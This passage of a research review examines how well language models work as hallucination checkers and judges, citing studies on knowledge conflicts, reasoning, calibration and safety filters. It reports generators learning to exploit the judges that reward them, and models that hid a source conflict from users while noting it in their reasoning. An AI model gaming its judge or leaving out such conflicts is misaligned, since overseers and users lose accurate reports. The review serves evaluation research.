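A second set of passages described people, places and institutions that don't exist. Qiu and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely to report uncertainty about these passages. In English, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 93% of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for 92%, compared with 7% for GPT-5 Mini and 2% for Qwen3-8B. The two small models correctly classified nearly all the passages as hallucinated, but a model that flagged everything would have scored perfectly on this set because every passage was invented. Qwen3-8B's near-chance score on the real subjects suggests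 that it had little ability to tell hallucinated passages from accurate ones.

Small models did not always give verdicts readily, though. On the English passages about real subjects, GPT-5 Mini was uncertain 56% of the time, more than any other model. Its verdicts were right about 84% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.4, which gave almost twice as many. GPT-5 Mini probably gave verdicts on easier passages, but such a model might still be useful to a builder who can send the undecided items elsewhere.

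Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on records of AI agents' work, which contain the evidence needed to spot an error. In a typical planted error, the agent misreports what a tool returned. The gap between strong and weak models was much smaller on these records. In English, GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 72%, and Qwen3-8B reached 67%, a gap of 6 points, compared with 31 points between the best and worst models on the altered passages. In Chinese, most models scored close to 50%. The large gap on the altered passages therefore probably reflects differences in the models' knowledge more than differences in how carefully they read.

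Two older studies had similar results. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) found that models caught a larger share of their own hallucinations when they had more of the relevant knowledge. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), which used real conversations, larger models generally did better than smaller ones. But the best of the six models had an F1 score of only 64%, and four caught no more than half the hallucinations.

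### Do answering rates predict checking accuracy?

Qiu and colleagues measured both answering and checking in the same 14 models, so their results help test whether models that hallucinate less are also better judges. Each model wrote descriptions of 90 subjects from Chinese Wikipedia, and another model calculated what share of the claims were true. These shares correlated at 0.83, out of a maximum of 1, with how precisely each model had located the altered words in the Chinese passages. The FaithJudge comparison, which covered only four models, suggested a similar relationship.

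This correlation is the best support for the assumption so far, but it covers only checks from memory, and it is based on how well models locate errors, not on how often they miss errors or raise false alarms. Qiu and colleagues suspect that both tasks mainly draw on the same memory of facts. If so, we can infer little from the correlation about a model whose hallucination rate is low because it often declines to answer.

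A much smaller test produced almost the opposite order. In *MonperrusBench*, the software researcher Martin Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models for his biography and counted the errors. Five models also judged the biographies.

| Model | Errors in its own biography | F1 score as a judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 0.81 |
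| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 0.93 |

The only model that made errors was the best judge. One biography is very little evidence, and it can't rank the four models that made no errors. The judges also received a list of the false statements to look for, so their task was closer to matching than to finding errors unaided. But the result shows how a model can avoid errors without being a good checker. Several models, including GPT-4o mini, wrote in their biographies that they lacked some information, which prevents mistakes in a model's own answer but doesn't help it find mistakes in another model's.

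The two results are compatible if a model's knowledge and reading skill carry over from answering to checking but its caution mostly doesn't. This is another reason to consider a model's accuracy alongside a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

A builder would also have to decide which hallucination rate to trust. Gemini 4 Argon has one of the lowest rates on AA-Omniscience, but on Vectara's summarisation table of 22 October 2026, as Hobbs and Hinson report it, its rate was 12.1%, worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's 7.0% and GPT-4.1's 5.6%. The two tables therefore lead to opposite conclusions about using Argon as a checker. No study yet seems to have compared either table's rates with how often models miss unsupported claims or flag supported ones, across a large set of current models.

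## Do judges follow the evidence they are given or their own knowledge?

More knowledge helps a checker that works from memory, but it can cause errors when the builder supplies a source. For example, a checker may pass the true but unsupported "2016" in the London election summary, which is a miss if the builder wants only supported claims. It may also raise a false alarm by flagging a supported claim that conflicts with its memory. In both cases, the checker follows its belief, meaning the answer it would give from memory, instead of the source.

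A stronger model has learned more that can conflict with a source, so it could be a less faithful checker than a weaker one. But it may also be better at ignoring what it has learned when instructed to. Experiments suggest that models trained to reason are much better at this than other models, although they still sometimes fail.

A judge's own beliefs can also cause errors when they are wrong. Churchill (2026), in *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination*, describes how a small company's AI agent dismissed a news item about an Anthropic release as a probable hallucination, though the release was real and two days old. Earlier, the company's panel of AI judges had unanimously rejected a genuine research finding because its dates fell after the models' training. These mistakes stopped once the company told the judges the current date. They are anecdotes from one company, but *Do Before You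 Judge* (2025) reports a similar effect in a controlled test. Its judges first answered each question and then used their answer as the reference. They became better at spotting wrong answers when their own answer was right, but did worse when it was wrong.

### Swapping the reference answer

*Judging Against the Reference*, published in January 2026, is the most direct test of whether judges follow the evidence. It took questions from four datasets and replaced each correct reference answer with a wrong one. The wrong reference was either another answer of the same type from the same dataset (a random swap) or a believable mistake written by GPT-5 (a plausible swap). Thirteen judges then graded answers against both the correct and the wrong references.

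One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The correct reference is Shere Khan, and a random swap changed it to Bing Russell. The question then gives four items to grade:

| Reference | Answer to grade | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |

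A judge that only compared the two names would get all four items right, while one that ignored the reference and relied on memory would get only the top two right. In its reasoning on the last item, GPT-4o wrote that the reference was wrong and that the correct answer was Shere Khan, then marked the answer it was judging as incorrect.

In the random-swap tests, all thirteen judges scored at least 92% on every dataset when given the correct references. The table shows how seven of them did on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, after a random swap. A false alarm here means rejecting an answer that matches the wrong reference, and a miss means accepting the true answer even though it contradicts the reference.

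| Judge | Accuracy lost (points) | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 73% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 50% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 23.7 | 46% | 5% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | 14.6 | 4% | 29% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49% | 11% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 7.2 | 2% | 16% |

Most judges did even worse on SciQ, a set of science questions. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B scored about 36% and 35% after the swap, well below the 50% that guessing would give. Random mistakes would not push scores that low, so these judges must often have graded from memory.

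Other results in the study also suggest that memory is the cause. When the researchers replaced the reference with a wrong answer that the judge had given, accuracy hardly changed. Judges resisted a wrong reference more when it named a famous person than an obscure one. They resisted wrong references less on questions about quickly changing facts, where their memories are presumably weaker.

Random swaps probably exaggerate the harm in ordinary use, because real answer keys rarely contain such implausible answers. With plausible swaps on NQ-Open, Qwen-3-30B lost only 5.8 points and GPT-4o 13.0. The study also covers only short factual questions, so judges may behave differently when they check a summary against a long document.

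### Prompting a judge to reason, and training it to

*Judging Against the Reference* concludes that larger models are no more faithful to the reference than smaller ones, and that prompting a judge to reason doesn't solve the problem. But in the paper's results, the judges trained to reason followed the reference far more faithfully than the rest. The paper also states that all judges lost substantial accuracy, although GPT-5, another reasoning model, lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset.

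Among judges that answer at once, larger models did not consistently lose fewer points. On NQ-Open with random swaps, Llama 3.1 lost 30.8 points with 8 billion parameters and 27.6 with 70 billion. Qwen 2.5 lost 23.7 points with 7 billion, 30.4 with 32 billion and 24.2 with 72 billion. But size did seem to help the thinking versions of Qwen 3. On SciQ, the larger one lost 13.8 points and the smaller one lost 40.0.

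The conclusion about prompting is based on one model, GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. The researchers prompted it to write up to five short points before its verdict. With random swaps, this made it less faithful on three of the four datasets, and on SciQ its loss grew from 48.7 points to 66.2. The researchers read 50 cases in which the added reasoning turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the reasoning relied on GPT-4o's own knowledge and contradicted the reference. But with plausible swaps, the same prompt reduced the loss on all four datasets, for example from 10.9 points to 2.3 on PopQA.

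The effect of prompting a model to reason therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect of training it to reason. When prompted to reason, GPT-4o sometimes used its reasoning to defend its belief. The thinking versions of Qwen evidently did so less often, but the study doesn't show why, because it didn't examine their reasoning. The two 30B versions are a fairly close comparison, though their training may differ in other ways. GPT-5 has no version without reasoning to compare it with.

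Reasoning training also changed which errors the judges made. With random swaps on NQ-Open, the thinking version of Qwen-3-30B raised almost no false alarms but missed slightly more errors than the ordinary version. The small thinking model was a more extreme case. On SciQ, it accepted 93% of the answers that matched the wrong reference, but also 76% of the true answers that contradicted it. It seems to have accepted an answer if either the reference or its own knowledge supported it, which would be a serious fault in a checker meant mainly to catch unsupported claims.

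Judges do better with plausible swaps, which look more like real disagreements. On SciQ, the thinking version of Qwen-3-30B missed 6% of the answers it should have rejected, while the ordinary version missed 37%. Its false-alarm rate was also lower, at 3% compared with 18%. On this evidence, a builder who needs a judge to stick to a reference should prefer a reasoning model of reasonable size, even if reasoning might make its confidence scores less informative.

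A more explicit prompt is an easier fix, but only a partial one. Warning GPT-4o that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and telling it to use only the reference reduced its loss on NQ-Open with random swaps from 37.3 points to 22.5.

Strictly following the reference also causes errors when the reference is incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that human annotators considered factually correct but that reference-based labels marked wrong. Judges given only the references gave these answers mean scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while judges given retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. In a larger set of 624 answers, judging by the reference wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left something out. A builder with incomplete references would do better to give the judge more evidence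 than to let it rely on its own knowledge.

### What *Task Matters* shows about GPT-5.2

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) suggests that frontier models may be more biased as judges than weaker models, citing results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. But in that study GPT-5.2 answered questions and never acted as a judge.

The researchers first established what each of six models believed, then gave each model passages that agreed with its belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model believed that a boulder had carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction might be that Mars's gravity had made them, and an absurd one that a dance party had.

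In one task, the models had to answer only from the passage, much as a judge has to grade only by its source. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that matched its knowledge. This is some evidence that its knowledge could interfere with judging. The paper describes this gap as the largest among the six models, but its full results show a larger drop for Qwen2.5-14B of about 46 points, from 87.4% to 41.6%.

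In another task, the models had to ignore the passage and answer from memory. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% with agreeing passages to 33.7% with plausible contradictory ones, because it followed passages it should have ignored. Sun and colleagues cite this drop in support of their warning about biased judges, which have the opposite fault of ignoring sources they should follow. If the result applies to judging at all, it suggests that GPT-5.2 might accept a plausible source too readily.

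In the paper, GPT-5.2 also had more usable questions than any other model after the researchers filtered for stable beliefs. This shows that it has many firm beliefs, but not that those beliefs determine its verdicts.

The study's only test of a judge used GPT-4o on 50 answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and human annotators and 0.90 between the humans themselves. With so few answers, a handful of verdicts could account for the gap, but in one disagreement GPT-4o clearly used its own knowledge. The question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The passage recommended polishing the decayed part with sandpaper and applying motor oil, and the answer repeated this advice. GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous, even though the prompt told it not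 to check facts. Many developers would welcome that verdict, but it was wrong under the rule the judge had to apply.

Whether a model follows a document also depends on how convincing the document is. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) uses this to reconcile two older studies. In one, researchers changed only a name in a passage, and models answered from memory 47% of the time. In the other, models read a fluent passage that argued for a different answer, and they followed it 96% of the time.

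Recent models behave similarly. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, questions that all five could answer correctly from memory. Each question came with a document that supported a wrong answer. On every dataset except one with blatantly false claims, the models adopted the document's answer more often than not. The GPT and Claude models kept their own answers more often than the others did.

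These models were answering questions, and a judge whose standard is the document would be right to adopt the document's answer. The more worrying finding for builders is that only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict between the document and the model's own knowledge. Gemini and the two open models often noted it in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation they gave the user. A checker's explanation may therefore omit such a conflict.

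### Judges that never see the source

If the builder doesn't supply the source, the judge has little but its own knowledge to go on. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), researchers at the company Hosho, measured the effect of leaving out the source in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, once with the source document and once without. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini.

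The three judges had balanced accuracies of 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The worst judge with the source scored almost 19 points higher than the best judge without it. Gemini, the cheapest, scored 79.5% with the source, so paying for Opus brought no benefit on this test.

One example shows why a better model can't make up for a missing source. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the generator replied that the passages it had retrieved did not settle the question, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts, because the error can't be detected without the passages. The same judge flagged the error when it also saw the passages.

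The stronger model, Opus, made better use of the source in a harder test. Judges had to quote the faulty text in answers from RAGTruth, a collection with human-marked errors. With the source, Opus had an F1 score of 0.476 and Gemini 0.336. Without it, they scored 0.217 and 0.193. Having the source still mattered more than the choice of model, since Opus without it scored lower than Gemini with it, but Opus may be worth paying for if a builder needs to know where the error is.

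Another experiment suggests that a judge's beliefs can make it less accurate even when it has no source text to check against. Gemini judged answers to short questions. When given both the question and the answer, it flagged 54% of the correct answers and had a balanced accuracy of 64.5%. When given only the answer, it flagged 20% of the correct answers and had a balanced accuracy of 79.0%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that seeing the question led Gemini to come up with its own answer and mark down anything different. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

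Judges can also follow the wrong evidence. On news summaries, Gemini's balanced accuracy was 76.9% when it had the article. When it also had a good summary written by a person, its balanced accuracy fell to 61.8% and its false-alarm rate rose from 31% to 70%. It probably flagged correct sentences because the human summary left those facts out. But on questions with a single right answer, a reference answer worked better than the supporting text, with a balanced accuracy of 91.9% against 85.2%. A reference answer is a good standard only if it covers everything a correct answer might contain.

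The judge often needs only a small part of the source. In a test on 166 RAGTruth answers, Gemini was given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text. It found 98% as many errors as with the whole source but raised slightly more false alarms. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and barely changed how many errors Gemini found.

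These results are less reliable where a judge described errors in its own words, because another model had to decide whether each description matched an error that annotators had marked. By that method, Gemini found about 40% more errors with the source than without it, but by a stricter method based on quoted text, it found slightly fewer. The LLM-AggreFact results avoid this problem because they compare yes-or-no verdicts directly with human labels.

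The researchers tested 81 of the 83 predictions they had written down. Only 32 met the target they had set, though 50 went in the predicted direction. For example, they expected that hiding the question would make a judge without a source worse, but it made the judge better. Many of the predictions came from cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves, and most of the numerical ones failed. The researchers kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet verify when they made them. Judges still had a broad advantage when they could see the source, but the paper's theory adds little support for that finding.

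### When bad feedback makes answers worse

A judge's mistakes matter more if another model acts on them. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini criticise responses to IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length or format. Gemini saw the responses but not the instructions, so it had to guess what the user had asked for. The models that wrote the responses then revised them using its criticism.

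The responses met 84% of the requirements before the models revised them using Gemini's feedback, and 70% afterwards. When the researchers told the models to revise without any feedback, the share rose to 87%. Gemini's feedback led the models to meet 90 requirements they had missed but break 331 that they had already met. Gemini had wrongly flagged 185 of those 331, and the models broke the other 146 while changing something else. Repeating the process lowered the share further. On a subset of 300 responses, it fell from 85% to 68% over three rounds.

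The researchers repeated the experiment on HaluEval, a set of factual questions, and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems. The table shows the share of requirements that were met, or answers that were correct, after one revision.

| Feedback | IFEval | HaluEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Gemini without the task or source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Gemini with the task or source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
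| None, only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Exact report from a program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

Hiding the whole instruction is an extreme test, since most judges at least see the user's request. In a later version, Gemini saw the request but not requirements such as format and length, as might happen if a company put these in a separate system prompt. Its feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points. On HaluEval, Gemini saw the question and lacked only the source. Its feedback did some harm, but not clearly more than an instruction to revise did.

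The low GSM8K score after an instruction to revise shows that revision itself can introduce errors. Without receiving any criticism, the model made 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model revising a finished calculation has nothing new to consult, whereas a model revising an IFEval response can reread the instruction.

The choice of judge mattered more when the judge could see the task or source. With that access, Gemini's feedback helped only a little on IFEval and made no clear difference on HaluEval or GSM8K. Feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5 raised results by 7 points on IFEval, 16 on HaluEval and 6 on GSM8K, but it lowered results on all three when Haiku couldn't see the task or source. A builder who feeds verdicts back to the generator therefore needs a judge that can see the task or source and whose complaints are usually correct.

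### A checker with little knowledge of its own

If a judge's own knowledge keeps it from following the evidence, a builder might try a model with very little knowledge. Kumar and colleagues tested a small entailment model, which estimates only whether one text follows from another. The model compared each claim in an answer with sentences from the source, and they combined the results into a graph of which sentences supported or contradicted each claim.

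On 390 RAGTruth answers, this method found 92.7% of the marked errors, and Gemini found 91.5% when given the source. The method raised 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 for Gemini. Both false-alarm rates are high, partly because the researchers counted every complaint Gemini made in any of three attempts. The graph was essential, since the same entailment model used in a simpler way found only 64% of the errors.

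The method failed on a set of summaries from HaluEval. It flagged 96% of the hallucinated summaries but also 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 52.2%. The entailment model treated much of the summaries' paraphrasing as unsupported. On LLM-AggreFact the method reached 62.1%, well below the 75.0% published for one of the specially trained MiniCheck models. A model with little knowledge to overrule the source can therefore still be an unfaithful checker if it doesn't recognise the same fact in different words.

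## Does reasoning before the verdict improve a checker?

Letting a checker reason before it gives a verdict usually makes more of its verdicts right. Models trained to reason were also better than other judges at following a reference answer that had been swapped for a different one. But reasoning first can make wrong verdicts look as certain as right ones, which is a problem for a team that can tolerate very few false alarms.

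### From a score to a verdict

Many checkers produce a score before a verdict. A decision model returns the score directly, as the probability that an answer contains an error. With a model that writes text, a builder can often read the score from the probabilities the model assigns to the next word. If the model is about to write its verdict and assigns 0.7 to "FAIL" and 0.3 to "PASS", the score is 0.7. A checker with the usual threshold of 0.5 would flag the answer, but one with a threshold of 0.8 would pass it.

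A team may need a high threshold, despite the extra misses, because most answers are sound. Suppose a company checks 10,000 answers a day, of which 200 contain unsupported claims. A checker that catches 83% of those and flags 17% of the sound answers has a balanced accuracy of 83%, but it raises 1,666 false alarms for 166 catches, so about ten out of eleven flags are wrong. If every flag makes the generator write a new answer, users wait longer and the company pays more, mostly to replace sound answers. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, there would be only 98 false alarms.

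Researchers compare checkers for such a team by raising each checker's threshold until it flags at most 1% of sound answers, then measuring the share of errors it still catches. Two checkers with the same accuracy can differ greatly on this measure, because it depends on how many errors score higher than nearly all sound answers.

### The same models with thinking on and off

In *Reasoning's Razor*, a 2025 paper from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues tested ten models as hallucination detectors, each with and without thinking. Each model received a question, a retrieved text and an answer, and had to judge whether the text supported the answer. The ten included ordinary Llama and Qwen models, three reasoning models, and two sizes of Lynx, a Llama model trained to detect hallucinations. The researchers prompted the ordinary models to reason, and switched off the reasoning models' thinking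 by inserting an empty thinking section. They also tested most of these models, and a specially trained Llama model, on recognising unsafe requests and responses.

The table shows the specially trained models and the three reasoning models. All figures are percentages, averaged over several datasets.

| Checker | Accuracy (off / on) | Errors caught at 1% false alarms (off / on) | Errors caught at 5% false alarms (off / on) |
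|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: trained Llama-3-8B | 76.9 / 80.6 | 40.0 / 13.8 | 62.6 / 46.0 |
| Hallucination: Lynx-8B | 71.9 / 83.0 | 46.5 / 35.4 | 59.0 / 60.5 |
| Hallucination: Lynx-70B | 76.4 / 86.5 | 56.0 / 52.7 | 69.1 / 68.5 |
| Hallucination: QwQ-32B | 81.4 / 85.8 | 51.8 / 39.2 | 65.6 / 69.1 |
| Hallucination: DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 81.4 / 85.0 | 51.3 / 35.0 | 65.9 / 66.0 |
| Hallucination: K2-Think | 83.1 / 85.7 | 54.4 / 53.3 | 69.6 / 68.2 |

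Thinking made every checker in the table more accurate, but each caught a smaller share of errors at a 1% false-alarm rate. The same was true of the ordinary models on hallucination detection, except that the smallest, Llama-3-1B, also became less accurate. At the imaginary company, Lynx-8B would catch about 93 of the day's 200 errors without thinking and 71 with it.

The largest drop, from 40.0% to 13.8%, was in safety detection, and much of it seems to come from the special training. Before that training, Llama-3-8B caught 31.8% of unsafe texts without thinking and 29.5% with it. Training raised the rate without thinking to 40.0% and cut the rate with thinking to 13.8%. The drops in hallucination detection were smaller and mostly disappeared at a false-alarm rate of 5%. At a rate of 15%, thinking was clearly better for some models. For example, QwQ-32B caught 84.8% of hallucinations with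 thinking and 77.4% without it.

The hallucination averages also depend heavily on one dataset, HaluEval, which supplies about two thirds of the answers. When all six datasets are weighted equally, QwQ-32B catches 29.7% of errors at a 1% false alarm rate without thinking and 28.8% with it, and the DeepSeek model catches about 30% either way. Lynx-8B still does much worse with thinking, catching 22.7% of errors versus 32.5% without it. So for the large reasoning models, the harm from thinking is less general than the headline averages suggest.

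On RAGTruth, however, thinking lowered the share of errors caught at a 1% false alarm rate for nine of the ten models. It also lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy from 83.6% to 77.8%. RAGTruth uses real model answers and is probably the closest of the six sets to everyday use, but it is fairly small, so the exact figures at such a strict threshold are uncertain.

### Why wrong verdicts look certain

Chegini and colleagues measured how a model's score changes as it reasons by cutting off the reasoning after each token and reading the score. In one case, Llama-3-8B initially gave a harmless user request a 9% probability of being unsafe, and that rose to 99% by the end of its reasoning. On average, scores for the other false alarms rose in a similar way, in both safety and hallucination detection.

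That average is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers included only false alarms, which by definition end with a high score. The distribution of all the scores is more convincing. With thinking on, the trained Llama model gave most texts a score below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when it was wrong. With thinking off, it gave many texts a score between 0.3 and 0.7, and its wrong verdicts tended to be less confident.

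This is not very surprising, because once a model has written several sentences arguing that an answer is unsupported, "FAIL" is almost the only word that fits. The score then mostly measures whether the verdict follows from the reasoning, rather than whether the reasoning is right.

A checker can become more accurate and yet catch fewer errors at a strict threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 sound answers and 100 faulty ones, so a false-alarm rate of 1% allows 10 false alarms.

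- Without thinking, 80 sound answers and 75 faulty ones score above 0.5. Only 10 of those sound answers score above 0.8, along with 50 of the faulty ones. With the threshold at 0.8, the checker catches 50 errors.
- With thinking, only 40 sound answers and 85 faulty ones score above 0.5, which is better on both counts. But all 125 score about 0.99, in no useful order. A threshold high enough to exclude 30 of the 40 sound answers would also exclude about three quarters of the faulty ones, so the checker catches about 21 errors.

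Rescaling the scores would not help, because it leaves their order unchanged.

### When thinking helped, and a way to combine both modes

On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19, thinking raised the share of errors QwQ-32B caught from 26.6% to 70.6%, with false alarms limited to 1%. The other two reasoning models also improved greatly. With thinking on, QwQ-32B's false-alarm rate on these questions was only 2.4% at the usual threshold, so few confident false alarms had to be excluded to reach 1%. But Lynx-8B did worse on the same questions with thinking (57.4%) than without (68.8%), so a builder can't tell from the subject alone which mode will be better.

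Thinking also helped when the check involved working something out. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company finances, it raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 60.2% to 89.5%. At a 5% false alarm rate, it raised the share of errors caught from 19.0% to 53.4%. But at a 1% false alarm rate, the model caught only 15.8% of errors even with thinking, so neither mode would satisfy a team that needed such a low rate on financial documents.

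Chegini and colleagues propose running the checker both with and without reasoning and averaging the two scores. An error that scores high both times then ranks above a sound answer that the model flags only when it reasons. On CovidQA, averaging caught 79.2% of the errors, more than either mode alone. For a team that already runs the checker with reasoning, the second run adds only a few tokens per verdict.

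On the safety datasets, averaging caught slightly more than either mode alone for three of five ordinary models. For the other two, it caught slightly less than thinking off. The larger gap was on Qwen2.5-32B, where averaging caught 33.0% and thinking off caught 36.1%.

The researchers also tried telling the model to call a text unsafe only if it was at least 90% certain. With thinking on and a 1% false alarm rate, this raised the share of unsafe texts that QwQ-32B caught on ToxicChat, a set of real user requests, from 21.5% to 40.1%. The prompt change is easy to make, but the models still did better overall without thinking.

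### Checkers without a usable score

All these results come from open models from 2025 or earlier, most with 32 billion parameters or fewer. The results also depend on the probabilities behind the verdict, which many commercial interfaces don't expose. A team using one of those interfaces often has to ask the model to write its confidence as a number.

Stated confidence was much less useful at a strict threshold. When QwQ-32B had to give a confidence from 0 to 100 along with its safety verdict, a threshold on that number caught 10.0% of unsafe texts without thinking and 15.5% with it, at 1% false alarms. The probabilities from the same prompt caught 30.6% and 16.8%. On several datasets, the stated numbers caught nothing. If a model writes "95" for hundreds of texts, the team can't tell which of those verdicts are best founded. Thinking did improve the stated numbers, so the advice to switch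 it off doesn't apply to a checker that reports its confidence this way.

Overconfidence persists in newer models. Liu and colleagues found it in all five decision models and in gpt-6-sol, which had to state its probabilities, and the GPT-6 models were more overconfident than the others. But the study did not compare verdicts with and without thinking, so its results don't show whether thinking makes recent models more overconfident.

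A team could also run a checker several times and use the share of "FAIL" verdicts as a score. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested whether agreement between repeated answers predicts that an answer is right. With pairs of models at 8 and 32 billion parameters, agreement was a slightly better predictor with reasoning off. For the smaller pair on unfamiliar material, the chance that a right answer showed more agreement than a wrong one was 87% with reasoning off and 81% with it on. The advantage held on only three of the five datasets, and the models were answering questions rather than checking answers. If a model tends to repeat the same mistake, running it several times may not recover the uncertainty lost through reasoning.

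### Later evidence from 2026

Two papers on safety filters found similarly polarised scores. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026), a classifier with 395 million parameters caught 44.8% of harmful texts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 10.1% for a filter that reasons first. The two have different architectures, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone. In a more controlled test in the paper, the same small Llama model was trained with and without written reasoning. The F1 scores were nearly equal, at 81.35 and 81.42, so in this case reasoning didn't produce the accuracy gain that Chegini and colleagues had found.

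*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined a 3-billion-parameter filter that reads text and images. After the filter reasoned, 99.8% of its scores were practically zero or one. It took about 10 seconds per verdict, compared with 68 milliseconds for a classifier that doesn't reason. When the filter rewrote its reasoning from scratch, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed.

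Na takes this stability as a sign that such filters choose a verdict before writing reasons for it. That doesn't fit well with the score that climbed from 9% to 99%. The two results may differ because the filters Na studied had learned from reasoning written to support a known label, while the Llama model in the Apple example had not. In both cases, the final score is weak evidence of whether the verdict is right.

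These filters are small and based on older models. Nobody seems to have repeated the Apple comparison at a 1% false-alarm rate on the strongest models of 2026, so a builder who uses one of those models would have to run that test.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately Qwen3 models chose the better of two responses with thinking on and off. It did not measure accuracy at a strict threshold. Thinking helped most in mathematics and coding, where a judge often has to check intermediate steps. On safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes did harm. In some of the failures, the reasoning brought in irrelevant considerations. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a router that decides for each item whether thinking is worth the extra computation. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the larger ones had less to gain from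 choosing between the modes.

*AdaGuard* (2026) trains a safety filter to make a similar choice. The filter gains a reward of 1.5 when reasoning corrects a wrong verdict and loses 1.25 when reasoning makes a right verdict wrong. The method uses these outcomes instead of the filter's confidence scores, which are all near zero or one and so can't show which cases need more reasoning.

Qiu and colleagues found that thinking only partly improved hallucination detection, and that the model's underlying ability still limited the result. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3-32B gave a source with impossible statistics almost the same weight as one with valid statistics, whether thinking was on or off. A checker with that weakness could reason at length from a source it should have questioned.

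### Judges that train other models

The evidence for reasoning is stronger when the judge supplies the reward for training another model. *CoVerRL* (2026) trains a generator and a verifier together on mathematics problems without an answer key. When the researchers removed the verifier's reasoning, its responses shrank within 100 training steps from more than 500 tokens to almost nothing, often just a statement that the answer was correct or wrong. Its verdicts were also less accurate throughout training.

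In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale studied tasks with no single right answer, such as writing an essay. They used grades from 0 to 9 given by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those grades, some directly and some after reasoning. They then used these small judges to supply the reward for training three other models, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results separately.

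When models were trained with a small judge that did not reason, that judge's grades climbed towards 9, but the grades from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. The models had learned to write answers that scored well only with the judge used in training. A larger judge that did not reason delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the grades from gpt-oss-120b kept rising too, most steeply after about 700 to 1,000 training steps.

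The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced models that gpt-oss-120b graded higher than those produced by the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning. An ordinary test of the judges would not have predicted this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the larger judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more, scoring 87.8 to the smaller judge's 85.9.

Reasoning helped only the judges that had first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Judges trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone had much the same trouble as judges that didn't reason. Giving non-reasoning judges a list of grading criteria from gpt-oss-120b brought their grades closer to that model's, but they still had much the same trouble. Judges that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning before each grade trained better models, on average, than those that wrote about 200 or 43.

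"Better" here means only that gpt-oss-120b gave higher grades, and models can also learn to exploit reasoning judges, including gpt-oss-120b. A developer who trains a generator against a judge would therefore need people to read some of the output, even when a second, stronger judge gives it a high grade.

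## When does a checker need strong reasoning or a different model family?

Some errors don't show up when a checker compares an answer with a text. Take this problem: the square of a positive whole number n is divisible by 12, so what is the largest whole number that must divide n? Suppose a generator gives this solution:

1. The problem says that n² is divisible by 12.
2. Since 12 = 3 × 4, both 3 and 4 divide n².
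3. Since 3 divides n², 3 divides n.
4. In the same way, since 4 divides n², 4 divides n.
5. Since 3 and 4 have no common factor, 12 divides n. The number 12 itself meets the condition, so the answer is 12.

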